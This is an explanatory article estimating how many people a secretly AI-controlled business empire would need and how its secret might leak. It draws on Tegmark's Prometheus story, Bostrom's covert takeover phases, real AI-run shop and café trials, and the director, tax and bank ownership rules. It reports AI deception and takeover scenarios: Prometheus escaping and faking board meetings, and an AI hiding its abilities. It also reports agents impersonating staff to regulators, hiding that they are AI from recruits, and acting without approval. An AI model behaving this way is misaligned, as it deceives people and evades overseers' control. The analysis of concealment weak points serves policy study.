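# How many people a covert AI business empire would need, and how likely the secret is to leak

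## What a covert AI business empire is and who would know about it

A covert AI business empire is a group of companies under the secret common control of an AI, or of a few people with an AI's help. The idea comes from writing about how advanced AI might let someone gain great power without the backing of an army or a government. In these scenarios, making money is usually an early step, because money buys computers, services and influence, and ordinary-looking companies are a convenient way to earn it. The best-known versions are thought experiments, and they differ widely on how many people the scheme needs and how many of them would have to know about it.

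### The Omega Team

Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) opens with the fullest version of this scenario, a short story that Nautilus printed as *The Last Invention of Man* (2017). The Omegas are a research group inside a larger AI company. Their chief executive chose them for commitment as well as talent, and warned them that governments would do almost anything to stop them or steal their code. Everybody else at the company sees them as likeable dreamers. One Friday morning, while their families think they are on a corporate retreat, they start up an AI called Prometheus, whose one great skill is programming better AI. By nightfall it has improved itself enough to earn money.

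The first earnings come from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people are paid small fees to do small online tasks. Prometheus can do about half the kinds of task on offer. The Omegas earn more than two dollars for each dollar they spend on rented computing, so their money doubles every eight hours until they reach about $1 million a day, the most they can earn without attracting attention. With this income, they never have to ask their own chief financial officer for cash, so one fewer person has reason to wonder what it is for.

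The team then moves into media. It considers and rejects the stock market and computer games (a cybersecurity specialist on the team argues that games would give Prometheus a way to escape). It settles on animated series, which Prometheus makes and a new company sells online. The company claims to buy its programmes from small producers in distant places. In Tegmark's story, it earns $10 million a day within a month and over $100 million a day after three months.

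The business now needs staff, and almost none of them know who they really work for. Spokespeople in a Manhattan office repeat the cover story. Screenwriters who have never heard of Prometheus develop new series. Engineers build data centres that belong on paper to unconnected companies, and the data centres' operators believe they are running an ordinary cloud-computing business. Scientists at several sites read research reports written by Prometheus and believe colleagues elsewhere wrote them. Within a few years the Omegas control battery, solar-panel, drug and robot companies around the world. Nobody notices that one group controls them all, thanks to what Tegmark calls "the hard work of a crack team of lawyers".

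Tegmark never says how many Omegas, lawyers or staff there are. The Omegas can all sit down together to watch their first film, so a few dozen seems a generous guess for them. The payroll must be far larger. A group that rivals the biggest media companies and also runs its own data centres and laboratories would plausibly employ thousands, even with an AI doing most of the creative work.

Later in the book, Tegmark tells a second version in which Prometheus escapes and builds the empire for itself. It still hires people, but no humans run the scheme. The most important employees are the spokespeople, who do not realise that Prometheus is simulating almost everyone they meet by video, from job interviews to board meetings. Prometheus needs far fewer lawyers because it drafts nearly all the legal documents itself.

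The story, including its revenue figures, is fiction, and Tegmark asks readers to treat it with caution. He points out that so large a project would be hard to hide from state surveillance even with the technology of 2017, and that progress in AI may make hiding it harder. He also notes that the Omegas get rich so quickly only because nobody else has comparable software. If rivals had it too, the price of such work would fall to almost nothing. An empire that had to grow at a more ordinary pace would have to keep its secret for longer.

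### Bostrom's single accomplice

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a much smaller number in *Superintelligence* (2014). He thinks one pliable accomplice would probably be enough when an AI planning a takeover needs someone to act for it in the physical world. He divides the takeover into four phases: researchers build an AI that can improve itself; it improves itself until it far exceeds human ability; it prepares in secret; and it acts openly once it is strong enough that it no longer needs secrecy. While preparing, the AI hides its abilities from its programmers and pretends to be docile. It may also do business, legal or illegal, to pay for computing power, data and influence.

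That estimate is for a different job, because Bostrom's accomplice follows some simple instructions once and doesn't have to sign accounts or answer a bank's questions for ten years. Commerce is only one of several routes he mentions, and he does not work out how many people it would take. His estimate also assumes that much greater intelligence brings correspondingly greater power. In a passage reprinted in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 8*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis objects that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, without a corresponding gain in power. He suggests that the AI might stand to people as an elephant stands to a mouse. If Davis is right, the AI would need more help than Bostrom allows.

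So the published scenarios run from one accomplice to a worldwide payroll, and neither end comes from anyone's attempt to count.

### Four company terms

Tegmark uses the term "shell companies" loosely when he writes of hiring employees for them. A shell company has little or no business of its own, and people use it to hold assets or ownership. *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018), a report by FATF and the Egmont Group, defines it as having no employees. (FATF, the Financial Action Task Force, sets international standards against money laundering; the Egmont Group is a network of national financial intelligence units.) A front company does real business while hiding who controls it or why, though the report uses the term more narrowly, for working companies that disguise illicit money. The Omegas' media company, with its office and spokespeople, is a front company. The difference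 matters for secrecy because anyone on a front company's staff might notice something, while a shell company involves only the people who set it up and sign for it.

Some of those signatories may be nominee directors, who are directors on paper but act on someone else's instructions. The practice is lawful in most countries. *Nominee Arrangements* (2024), by CFATF, the task force's Caribbean counterpart, calls the party giving the instructions the nominator. It stresses that a nominee director is never the beneficial owner, the human being who ultimately owns or controls the company. A nominee, unlike a screenwriter or a technician, therefore knows at least that someone else gives the orders.

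A few people who use an AI to run their companies are still the beneficial owners, however well they hide. An AI acting alone fits poorly under the definition of a beneficial owner, which requires a human being.

### Three secrets, with different people able to tell them

The secret of such an empire consists of three facts: a very capable AI exists, an AI makes the business decisions, and many apparently separate companies share one controller. Someone can know one of these facts without suspecting the others. The table shows who could reveal each fact in Tegmark's two versions of the story. Where he doesn't specify this, the entries are inferred from people's jobs.

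| What is secret | Who could reveal it when the Omegas are in charge | Who could reveal it when the AI is in charge |
|---|---|---|
| A very capable AI exists | The Omegas | The Omegas, who built it |
| An AI makes the decisions | The Omegas, who follow its plans | A spokesperson who works out that the board is simulated |
| The companies share one controller | The Omegas, the lawyers, any nominee directors | A smaller number of lawyers, any nominee directors |

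These secrets can come out separately. A data-centre engineer could reveal that the machines are running an astonishingly capable AI without knowing that a solar-panel company in Finland answers to the same people. A lawyer might publish the entire ownership chart, and most readers would conclude that a publicity-shy billionaire owned many companies. To expose the empire, someone has to connect the common control with the AI, though discovering either could start an inquiry that finds the other. Where capable AI is already sold openly, its existence is hardly a secret, so concealment depends on hiding the other two facts.

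It also matters whether outsiders know that there is a secret. In *Deep Secrecy* (2010), a paper about government secrecy, the legal scholar David Pozen distinguishes deep secrets from shallow ones. A secret is shallow if people know that someone is withholding something from them but not what it is, and deep if they don't know even that. The distinction comes from the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, who pointed out that people can decide whether to look for a shallow secret, but no amount of vigilance helps them against a perfectly deep one.

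Some of the Omegas' secrets stay deep longer than others. Within months of the media company's launch, commentators are speculating that it has a powerful AI, and the Omegas have to pay for a disinformation campaign. The common control of the technology companies stays deep for much longer, because nobody thinks to ask whether a battery maker in South Korea is connected to a drug company in Boston. A bank that deals with a company with no identifiable owner may never learn who the owner is, but it knows that this information is missing.

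### Who is in on it

The people around such an empire fall into three groups, according to what they know.

A full-knowledge insider knows that an AI, or the hidden group behind it, runs the whole enterprise. One example is the cybersecurity specialist who talked the Omegas out of making computer games, who could reveal all three secrets.

A partial-knowledge insider knows that someone is hiding ownership or control, but not who or why. One example is a lawyer who sets up the chain of intermediaries between the Omegas and their companies. Tegmark does not say how much these lawyers know. They almost certainly knew they were concealing an owner, but they could do the work without hearing about Prometheus.

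An unwitting worker is employed by one of the companies and believes it is an ordinary business. Data centre technicians are the clearest example, but nearly everyone else on the payroll is unwitting too.

People can move between the groups. A spokesperson who notices after three years that no colleague has ever turned up in person is no longer quite unwitting. A job title does not determine which group someone belongs to. FATF and Egmont Group studied 106 cases of concealed ownership, most of which involved professional intermediaries such as lawyers, accountants and firms that set up companies for clients. They judged about half of those intermediaries complicit and the rest unwitting or negligent. The sample includes only schemes that investigators found.

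### Why headcount is a poor guide

An organisation's size alone does not determine whether it can keep a secret. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed about 130,000 people at its peak, but Bostrom notes that the vast majority were construction workers or building operators. He uses the figure to distinguish the number of people who build a thing from the number who control it, which people often confuse. Secrecy also depends on how many people understand what they are part of, and that number may be very different from the other two.

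Suppose one company employs 5,000 people, of whom four know everything and ten others know only that the owner is hiding. A second company employs 60, of whom 15 know everything and 20 others know that something is wrong. Judged by headcount, the first looks more than eighty times as exposed, but the second has more people who know at least part of the secret, 35 compared with 14. Any of the first company's 4,986 unwitting workers might stumble on a clue, but on an average day they could disclose only that they work for a streaming service.

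Pozen similarly distinguishes state secrets by how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. Fifteen friends with the same stake in success would probably keep a secret better than fifteen hired professionals in six countries, but even the friends may turn on each other. Bostrom describes a conspiracy of a hundred in which sixty could seize power and shut out the rest, after which thirty-five of the sixty could do the same to the other twenty-five, and so on. Any member who foresees this has reason to worry about being shut out next. A single AI would have no such factions, which is one reason some people claim that AI removes the need for human cooperation.

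The risk of a leak also depends on how long insiders must stay quiet. Ten people are much more likely to keep a secret for six months than for twenty years. The Omegas need to keep theirs for some years. IAI's *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* suggests that a patient AI, which does not age, might prefer to act covertly and with restraint over periods that human planners hardly consider. Such a long plan is riskier if it involves people, because they retire, quarrel, fall ill and get divorced, and their replacements have to learn at least part of the secret to do the job.

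Finally, somebody has to believe the person who talks. In the Omega story, the correct theory circulates during the first months but has no effect because the people voicing it are guessing. Bostrom thought that officials might be slow to take the subject seriously if it became associated with cranks and hype. A technician who announces that a secret AI owns the data centre would face that problem. A lawyer with the share registers and written instructions would be easier to believe, at least about who owns what, and could cause trouble for the empire without mentioning AI.

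## The work an AI-run business still needs people for

Before 2025, anyone guessing how many people an AI-run business needs had little evidence beyond stories like Tegmark's. Since then, several companies have handed real businesses to AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks using tools such as a browser or an email account) and published the results. The businesses are tiny and their owners weren't trying to hide anything, but the trials show which jobs the agents kept handing back to people and how much those people had to know.

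### A fridge, a shop and a café

In spring 2025 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop from a self-service fridge in its San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, did the physical work. Its staff restocked the fridge for an hourly fee and also acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius. The shop lost money, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend*. Claudius sold tungsten cubes below cost, offered a staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff, and for a while told people to pay into an account that did not exist. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind.

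By August 2025, seven such machines were in the offices of AI and related companies. The agents made all the business decisions. Andon Labs' staff helped with ordering and physical tasks for a fee, according to the company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025).

Newer models and better software improved the results. Anthropic's follow-up, also called *Project Vend* (2025), describes a second phase in which the shop expanded to New York and London and most of the loss-making weeks disappeared. One of the most useful changes was making Claudius check prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent, installed as chief executive, helped much less. It approved about eight requests for lenient treatment of customers for each one it refused.

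People still did a lot of the work. Claudius could not pay for anything itself, so it had to go to a human before each purchase. Humans also delivered the goods, stacked the shelves and stepped in when the agents got into trouble. One employee talked both agents into a contract for onions at a price fixed months ahead, and the deal would have gone through if a colleague had not pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After a report of shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire the person who reported it as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated the agent running a machine in their newsroom into giving away its whole stock, and it went bankrupt.

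In April 2026 Andon Labs began a bigger experiment, taking a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco. It gave an agent called Luna a company credit card, a budget of $100,000 and instructions to design the shop, stock it and hire staff, according to The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026). Luna advertised the jobs, interviewed candidates by phone and had hired three people by August, when it dismissed one of them for arriving late to 17 of 23 shifts. Luna relied on humans for this dismissal, which made headlines as the first by an AI boss. Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026) reports that Luna had forgotten its own attendance policy until humans told it to check. Humans then reviewed the decision and carried it out, according to Pandey's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*. In September a visiting journalist found the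 shop without customers and losing money fast.

Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm the same month, with a budget of $21,000 and an agent called Mona, built on Google's Gemini, in charge. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff on LinkedIn, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. It then ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees. Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, reports that the café had taken $5,700 and spent over $16,000 by mid-May. In its first week of stocking up, Mona bought 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove and suggested cooking them in the high-speed oven. The baristas explained that the eggs would probably explode. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes this episode and adds that the staff put the strangest purchases on a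 "Hall of Shame" shelf in full view of customers.

The best models could run a vending machine at a profit by the end of 2025. But the shop and the café were still losing money in September 2026, partly because of high rents and the wages of their human staff, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026). Human labour was therefore a large part of the cost.

### Businesses with no premises

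An online business doesn't need to rent premises or handle physical stock. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes one model running a live app for a day, and the same group's *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) repeats the experiment with seven models and more time. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup, bought existing businesses for its agents to run. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each founded five companies.

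| Trial | What the AI started with | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck Labs, one model | A working iPhone app with 61 users, and $350 | 24 hours | Five more users, no new revenue, $447 lost |
| Bottleneck Labs, seven models | $300 and a computer each | 72 hours | No revenue, nearly $3,200 lost |
| Skyfall AI, reported by Stanciuc | Three small online businesses that Skyfall had bought | Still running in November 2026 | Monthly revenue up 127.7% at one, 3% below its purchase level at another, third too new to judge |
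| Andon Labs, three models | $1,000 for each of 15 new businesses | 77 hours | 12 sales, all 15 lost money |

Most of the money Bottleneck Labs lost with the seven models, about $2,800, went on running the models. The only business in the table that clearly grew already had revenue when the AI took over, and its human owner sets the direction and approves the most important decisions.

The Andon Labs trial is the strictest test of doing without people. It began on 30 November 2026 with current models, and the rules allowed no human help. But Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that Andon Labs supplied each company with a US bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments and web hosting. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 per company and no sales. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales and lost $203 on average, while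 Gemini 4 Neon lost $256. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), puts the revenue at $698 and reports that Astra had worked out that doing nothing would be most profitable.

The lack of profit is weak evidence about the agents' ability, because few human founders would turn a profit in three days either, especially under rules that forbade unsolicited sales messages. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* is a longer test, in which a model manages a simulated vending business for a year. GPT-6 Astra finished with about $15,500, the best result on the September 2026 leaderboard. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000. Models are improving quickly, so that gap may not last. The trials' division of labour between people and agents is probably a better guide to the future than their profits, because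 some of it doesn't depend on how capable the agent is.

### Which jobs need a person, and what that person learns

**Product.** An online company can leave most product work to AI. GPT-5.6 Sol's engineering on the app impressed Bottleneck Labs, and companies in the Andon Labs trial, such as Translated by Tomorrow and Same Day Funeral Programs, had to deliver their products to customers within 24 hours. A freelancer who fixes a bug or draws a logo needs to know what the client wants and who will pay, but not who owns the company.

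**Sales.** Agents have done worst at sales. GPT-5.6 Sol spent much of its day looking for a way to reach customers. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses from an online forum and sent so much spam that one recipient complained in public. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its service providers blocked it, then billed strangers $12,431 for work it had not done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices. A business that depends on staying unnoticed could hardly use agents like these. A human salesperson would do better and could remain an unwitting worker, since sales staff in ordinary companies often never meet the owner.

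**Customer support.** The agents handle ordinary questions well but do badly when customers push them or when there are too many customers. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, describes a test with about 25 journalists at Fortune. An Andon Labs agent rejected a forged letter on hotel notepaper, but it lost track of several orders and recorded items as bought when they weren't. Somebody has to sort out such cases. That person needs the authority to give a refund but doesn't need to know who is ultimately in charge.

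**Bookkeeping.** Small firms already use agents to monitor their finances, but agents can also create false records, like those in the Fortune test or the payment account that Claudius invented, so a person still needs to check the books against the bank statements. That person sees more of the business than almost any other employee. They might notice nothing odd in a single company with ordinary customers, but if money keeps moving to and from other companies for no obvious reason, they have a good chance of becoming a partial-knowledge insider. Outside accountants see the same records and also have a professional duty, which a later section covers.

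**Hiring and managing.** An AI can now recruit people who may not know what they are joining. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF* reports that Luna didn't mention being an AI when it judged that the truth would put a candidate off. Hiding this from someone who works for the AI every day is much harder. Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?* describes a barista at the Stockholm café who was hired after a 30-minute interview with Mona. Mona then messaged him at all hours of the night, forgot his holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for supplies himself. He knew Mona was an AI, but a few weeks of this would make most people suspicious if they hadn't been told. Better memory would fix some of these problems and a human supervisor could reduce the rest, but the supervisor would then notice them instead.

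People also backed up the AI manager in the trials. Andon Labs formally employs the shop's workers and guarantees their pay, and one of its staff said the company would have stepped in if Mona had set a poor salary. A covert business could drop these protections, but it would still need a legal employer, and therefore the directors and signatories discussed in the next section.

**Physical work.** An AI-run business still needs baristas, couriers and shelf-stackers. As Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs joked to Fortune, "There's no API for a coffee maker," meaning no interface through which software can control one. These workers can do their jobs without knowing who runs the company. Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026) found that most customers in the café's first weeks had no idea an AI was in charge, although some came because they were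 curious about it. But the eggs and gloves are a warning that manual workers see a company's mistakes up close and may find them funny enough to put on display.

**Running the computers.** A company's website and tills need maintenance, and so does the AI itself. Agents can do some of this work. When two of Skyfall's agents kept passing a website update back and forth because one of them lacked the necessary access, the system changed its own rules so that a third agent would settle such disputes. Other faults went to people. According to its post *On Running a Real Business*, Luna ordered tinned seafood and changed staff schedules without approval, but immediately reported a broken checkout tool to the humans it calls the Board. Website technicians can do their work without knowing the secret. Of all the operating staff, the person who holds the AI's administrator password, reads its logs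 and can switch it off seems the most likely to need full knowledge. An AI that maintained its own software would not need such a person, but no business trial has run that way. In each one, the people who set up the agent were still there.

**Partners and officials.** Mona dealt with wholesalers and the city by itself, and the café passed an inspection by Sweden's labour authorities. But Mona also impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*, presumably because a human name seemed more likely to get an answer. If a regulator had phoned either employee, the impersonation would quickly have been exposed. A real representative can answer questions about opening hours or fire exits without knowing who owns the company. But a large supplier or an inspector may ask who makes the decisions, and then the representative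 has to know, admit to not knowing, or repeat what someone else has said. Tegmark's spokespeople repeat what they are told, which works in the story because the simulated board is flawless.

Of these operating jobs, only the AI's administrator needs to know the whole secret. Bookkeepers, supervisors and representatives are the most likely to find out part of it. The people who approve, repair, employ and intervene know the most. Petersson leaves them out when he says his businesses have no human "decision-makers", although that is a fair description of an ordinary day at the café.

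### What a small payroll leaves out

People who expect tiny companies usually point to revenue per employee, a year's sales divided by the number of staff. In the extreme case, a founder works alone and has AI agents answer sales emails and monitor the finances. *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (International Business Times, 2026) describes entrepreneurs working this way, although the million dollars in its title is a forecast.

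Revenue per employee is a bad measure of how many people a company depends on. The Claude companies in the Andon Labs trial had some revenue and no employees, so their revenue per employee was infinite, but they all lost money. Luna's shop could also be counted as having no staff, because the people behind the counter are on Andon Labs' payroll.

A hypothetical company with ten employees and sales of $20 million a year sells $2 million per employee. If it also pays 15 freelance designers and engineers, 20 people at a call centre and five at a warehouse, then 50 people do its work and sales per person are $400,000, though only ten people are on the payroll. That count excludes the staff of its cloud provider, its payment processor and the sites that carry its advertisements. Most of them will never hear of the company, but a few can look at its account at any time.

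So a business with a short payroll can still have contact with many people, though not all fifty should be counted as collaborators. A call-centre worker with a script knows very little, probably less than an employee, who hears gossip and notices who never comes to the office. Outsourcing tends to reduce what each person knows but increase the number of organisations that hold records of the company. Suppliers keep these contracts, invoices, emails and login histories after the job ends. They also have other clients and no particular reason to be loyal to this one.

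The online trials show how quickly such outsiders can react. The email providers that blocked Qwen 3.8 didn't know, or need to know, what it was or who had set it up. The forum user who complained about Grok's spam was also an outsider. Both experiments in near-total automation attracted unwelcome attention within 72 hours from people an employee count would leave out.

### Owning factories or data centres

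An online business can rent almost everything and needs very few people in the same building. It runs its product on other companies' servers, moves its money through outside payment systems, and can fill any of its human jobs with strangers on short contracts.

A factory or data centre needs builders, electricians, maintenance crews, guards and somebody to sign for deliveries. Fire officers and safety inspectors visit, and the neighbours may object to the noise. In Stockholm, a café serving 50 to 80 customers a day had to deal with permits, wholesalers and a labour inspection within its first weeks, and a data centre is much more complicated. Petersson thinks an AI could fully replace the people who run a vending business now, those at a company like Walmart in about two years and those in health care in five. His estimates vary with regulation and the unpredictability of the physical world,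 rather than with the intelligence required. He sells the idea of AI-run companies, so his dates may be too early.

Most of the extra workers could still be unwitting, like the data-centre technicians in Tegmark's story. But each additional site needs a manager, and the secret is harder to keep from managers because they ask for bigger budgets, argue with head office and wonder why nobody from there ever visits.

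A company that rents computers doesn't have to employ people to run a data centre, but its cloud provider can see how much computing it uses and which account pays for it. A company with its own data centre can keep this information to itself, but has to find a site manager, an electricity supplier and technicians.

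## Roles the law reserves for a human being

However few people an AI-run business needs for its daily work, the law requires certain roles to be held by a natural person, meaning a human being rather than a company or other legal person. This is mostly so that there is somebody to hold responsible. A company has to fill nearly all of these roles to get from registration to its first bank payment. The agents in Andon Labs' 77-hour trial could do without human help partly because their companies already had bank accounts.

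### Directors

A company's founder doesn't have to be human. Andres Knobel, a researcher at the campaign group Tax Justice Network, points out in *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (ACAMS Today, 2025) that most countries, if not all, require a person to register a company, but an existing company counts as one. An AI doesn't count, and it has no official name or address to put on the form. The first role that needs a human is usually director.

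In the UK, *Companies Act 2006, Part 10* requires a private company to have at least one director and a public company at least two. At least one director must be a human being aged 16 or over. Another company can also be a director but, according to the official note on *Companies Act 2006, Section 155*, it can't be the only one. British law had no such limit before 2006. A post on the blog of the University of Oxford Faculty of Law (2017) argues that reserving boards for humans rules out a promising alternative, in which a specialist firm serves as the whole board. Parliament has instead moved to restrict corporate directors further. In 2015 it passed a general ban on them, with room for exceptions, but by August 2026 the ban had come into force only for limited purposes.

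If a company has no human director, the government can order it to appoint one, and must give it between one and three months to do so. If they ignore the order, the company and the officers at fault commit an offence punishable by a fine, with a further fine for each day the breach continues. For this offence, the officers include any shadow director, a person whose instructions the directors habitually follow. So the people behind a nominee director could be liable, but an AI giving the same instructions could not, because it isn't a person.

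A human director risks much more than that fine. The law firm Trowers & Hamlins points out that directors can be personally liable for wrongful trading, which means carrying on when insolvency has become unavoidable. They can also be prosecuted and disqualified.

Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, is stricter about who can be a director. The Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* requires every director to be a natural person, but a company needs only one. That person can also hold all the company's other offices and can make board decisions by signing a consent, without a meeting. The business must be run "by or under the direction of" the board, which leaves room to delegate most of the work to software.

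However, a Delaware director who simply approved an AI's proposals would take a legal risk. The statute protects directors who rely in good faith on the company's records, or on reports from its officers, employees and outside experts. Since an AI is none of these people, the director would probably have to argue that the AI's output counted as a company record.

Some countries, including the Netherlands, let one company be another's sole director, though the Dutch civil code makes the human directors of the managing company share its liability. France has a similar rule for the president of a simplified joint-stock company. In the US, directors of corporations must be human, but Rhee (2025) notes in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* that a legal person may manage a non-corporate firm, including the popular limited liability company. The managing company needs managers of its own, so the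 chain normally still ends with a human.

The British and Delaware statutes don't limit how many boards one person can join. India's Companies Act 2013 bars anyone from being a director of more than 20 companies at once, and it requires an ordinary private company to have at least two directors.

### Identity checks at the UK registry

Until recently, Companies House, the UK company registry, did not check that a director existed. Since 18 November 2025, anyone forming a company or joining a board has had to verify their identity first. Existing directors had up to a year to do so, depending on when their company's next annual statement was due. Companies House (2025) reported that over a million people had verified voluntarily before the rule took effect.

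A director of several companies needs to verify their identity only once, according to the accountancy firm BGM in *Companies House identity verification begins rollout*. The director then receives an 11-character personal code. Companies House's *Making identity verification simple secure and trusted* (2025) tells people to provide the code and a verification statement for each role they hold. *Companies House identity verification*, a guide from the accountants' professional body ACCA, adds that someone who is both a director and an owner must provide the code separately for each role. People who don't verify can't file documents or start companies, and they may commit an offence by continuing to act as directors.

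A person on the boards of 100 companies goes through one identity check but makes at least 100 statements, which tie all the companies to the same verified human. As of August 2025, checks on corporate directors and on the officers of companies that own other companies were still to come, according to Law Donut's *Company directors to provide identity verification from November*.

### A responsible party for the US tax authority

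An American corporation needs an employer identification number (EIN) from the IRS, the federal tax authority, to file its taxes. The IRS's *Instructions for Form SS-4* (2025) require every applicant except a government body to name a human "responsible party", defined as the person who ultimately owns or effectively controls the company. A publicly traded corporation names its principal officer. If the responsible party changes, the company has 60 days to report it.

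A nominee can't apply for a company's employer identification number, and a company that has listed one as its responsible party must correct the record. The IRS's *Responsible parties and nominees* describes a nominee as someone with limited authority to act for a company while it is being formed, and little or no control over its assets. Whoever signs the application, the IRS's *Form SS-4* (2025), declares under penalties of perjury that it is true, correct and complete. A deliberate lie can be a felony, with up to three years in prison.

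This definition is awkward for a company that an AI runs, because the responsible party must have enough control to direct the company and its money "as a practical matter". A named human who approves everything the AI proposes probably qualifies if they could overrule it and empty the account at any time. Someone without that power is hard to distinguish from a nominee, and if no other human is in control, the company has no one it can truthfully name as the responsible party.

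One person can be the responsible party for any number of companies, but each corporation in a group needs its own EIN, and the IRS issues only one per responsible party per day. Getting EINs for a hundred companies would therefore take one person at least 100 days. That would slow down Tegmark's Omegas, but it is not a major obstacle to a plan that runs for years.

### Who has to disclose an owner

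A company's beneficial owner is human by definition, and one human can own any number of companies. Countries differ in whether a company must tell anyone who its beneficial owner is.

The US came close to a general rule and then abandoned it. Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to create a federal database of beneficial owners for investigators. The Treasury's reporting rule took effect in January 2024 and covered about 32 million companies, according to Bisanz, Resnikoff and colleagues in *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. After a series of court challenges, the Treasury exempted all domestic companies in March 2025. That left about 20,000 foreign companies registered to do business in the US, roughly one in 1,600 of those originally covered.

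In August 2026 the Treasury made the exemption permanent and announced that FinCEN, its financial crimes unit, would delete the information it already held on Americans (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). Foreign companies still covered by the rule must report their foreign owners, but not their American ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the old requirement burdensome and said that removing it would not compromise national security.

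In October, twenty states and the District of Columbia asked a federal court in Oregon to overturn the rule and stop the deletion, arguing that the Treasury had in effect rewritten the Act. Sidley's *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN's Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule* reports that the exemption remains in force while the case proceeds. The deletion should be complete by February 2027, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Leads Lawsuit Against Trump Administration Rule* (2026). If the states win after that, companies might have to report again, but investigators could have lost the old records.

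The UK instead has a public register on which a company must name its "people with significant control". These are broadly people who hold more than 25% of the shares or votes, can appoint or remove most of the board, or have significant influence in some other way. They must now also verify their identities, and knowingly filing false information is an offence.

EU countries also keep central registers of beneficial owners, but most of the public can't freely search them. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in November 2022 that opening the registers to everybody interfered too much with owners' privacy. Access now generally requires a legitimate interest, which journalists and anti-corruption groups can usually show. Knobel reports that only a few of the more than 140 jurisdictions in his organisation's 2025 survey had public registers. So in most places, a customer or competitor can't simply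 look up who owns a company.

### The bank account

American banks still have to ask who owns a company, even though the federal database no longer collects that information. The eCFR regulation *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers* requires a bank to identify two kinds of people when a company opens an account. The first is anyone who owns 25% or more of the company, so there can be at most four. The second is a single person with significant responsibility for running it, whom bankers call the control person. An owner can also be the control person, so the bank must identify between one and five people. Some customers are exempt, including other regulated banks and companies with publicly traded shares.

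Indirect ownership also counts toward the 25% threshold at which a bank must identify an owner. In an example from FinCEN's *CDD Rule Consolidated FAQs* (2026), Betty owns 20% of a company through one intermediary and 16⅔% through another. Her total is 36⅔%, so the bank must identify her. It doesn't have to identify Carl and Diane, who own 16⅔% each. If nobody reached 25%, the bank would still have to identify a control person.

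The person who opens the company's account certifies that the information about its owners and control person is accurate to the best of their knowledge. This person doesn't have to be an owner or the control person. Knowingly giving a bank false information can be a federal crime. The bank verifies the identities of the people named but can accept what the customer says about ownership unless it knows of a reason to doubt it. It must keep the identifying information for five years after the account closes, so it may still have the names after the company is dissolved.

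As with the tax number, the company must name its real owners rather than nominees. FinCEN also expects the control person to be a high-level official who is responsible for how the organisation is run and has access to information about its daily operations. This requirement matters more for secrecy than the number of people does. Unlike a data-centre technician, someone who fitted that description would almost certainly notice that an AI was making the decisions, or that instructions kept arriving from an owner whose name wasn't in the bank's file. The control person is therefore either an insider of some kind or someone whose role the company has misdescribed to its bank.

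The rules are easing somewhat for existing customers. Since February 2026, banks have been allowed to skip the ownership questions when a company opens a second or third account, as long as they have no reason to doubt the earlier answers. FinCEN proposed in November to write this relief into the regulation. The proposal would also stop banks from accepting an individual taxpayer number in place of a Social Security number when they identify an owner. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). The law firm welcomes the relief, since banks learn little by asking a customer the same question twice. The relief makes less difference to a group of 100 companies, because each one is a new customer when it first opens an account at a bank.

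British banks apply a similar test. They look for anyone who holds more than 25% of the shares or votes, or who controls the company by other means. If they can't find such a person, they can name a senior manager instead.

Once the account is open, these ownership rules don't require a human to approve each payment.

### Laws against AI personhood

If the law treated an AI as a person, some of these roles might no longer need a human. English law doesn't, and in June 2026 Trowers & Hamlins found no proposal before Parliament to change that. Argentina's president, however, has introduced a bill for companies with no humans in them.

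In the United States, Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, along with animals, inanimate objects and features of the environment. Utah followed in 2024, forbidding its government bodies and courts to grant or recognise legal personhood in an AI. Ohio legislators introduced House Bill 469 in 2025, which went further by proposing to bar AI systems from owning property and from serving as a company's director, officer or manager.

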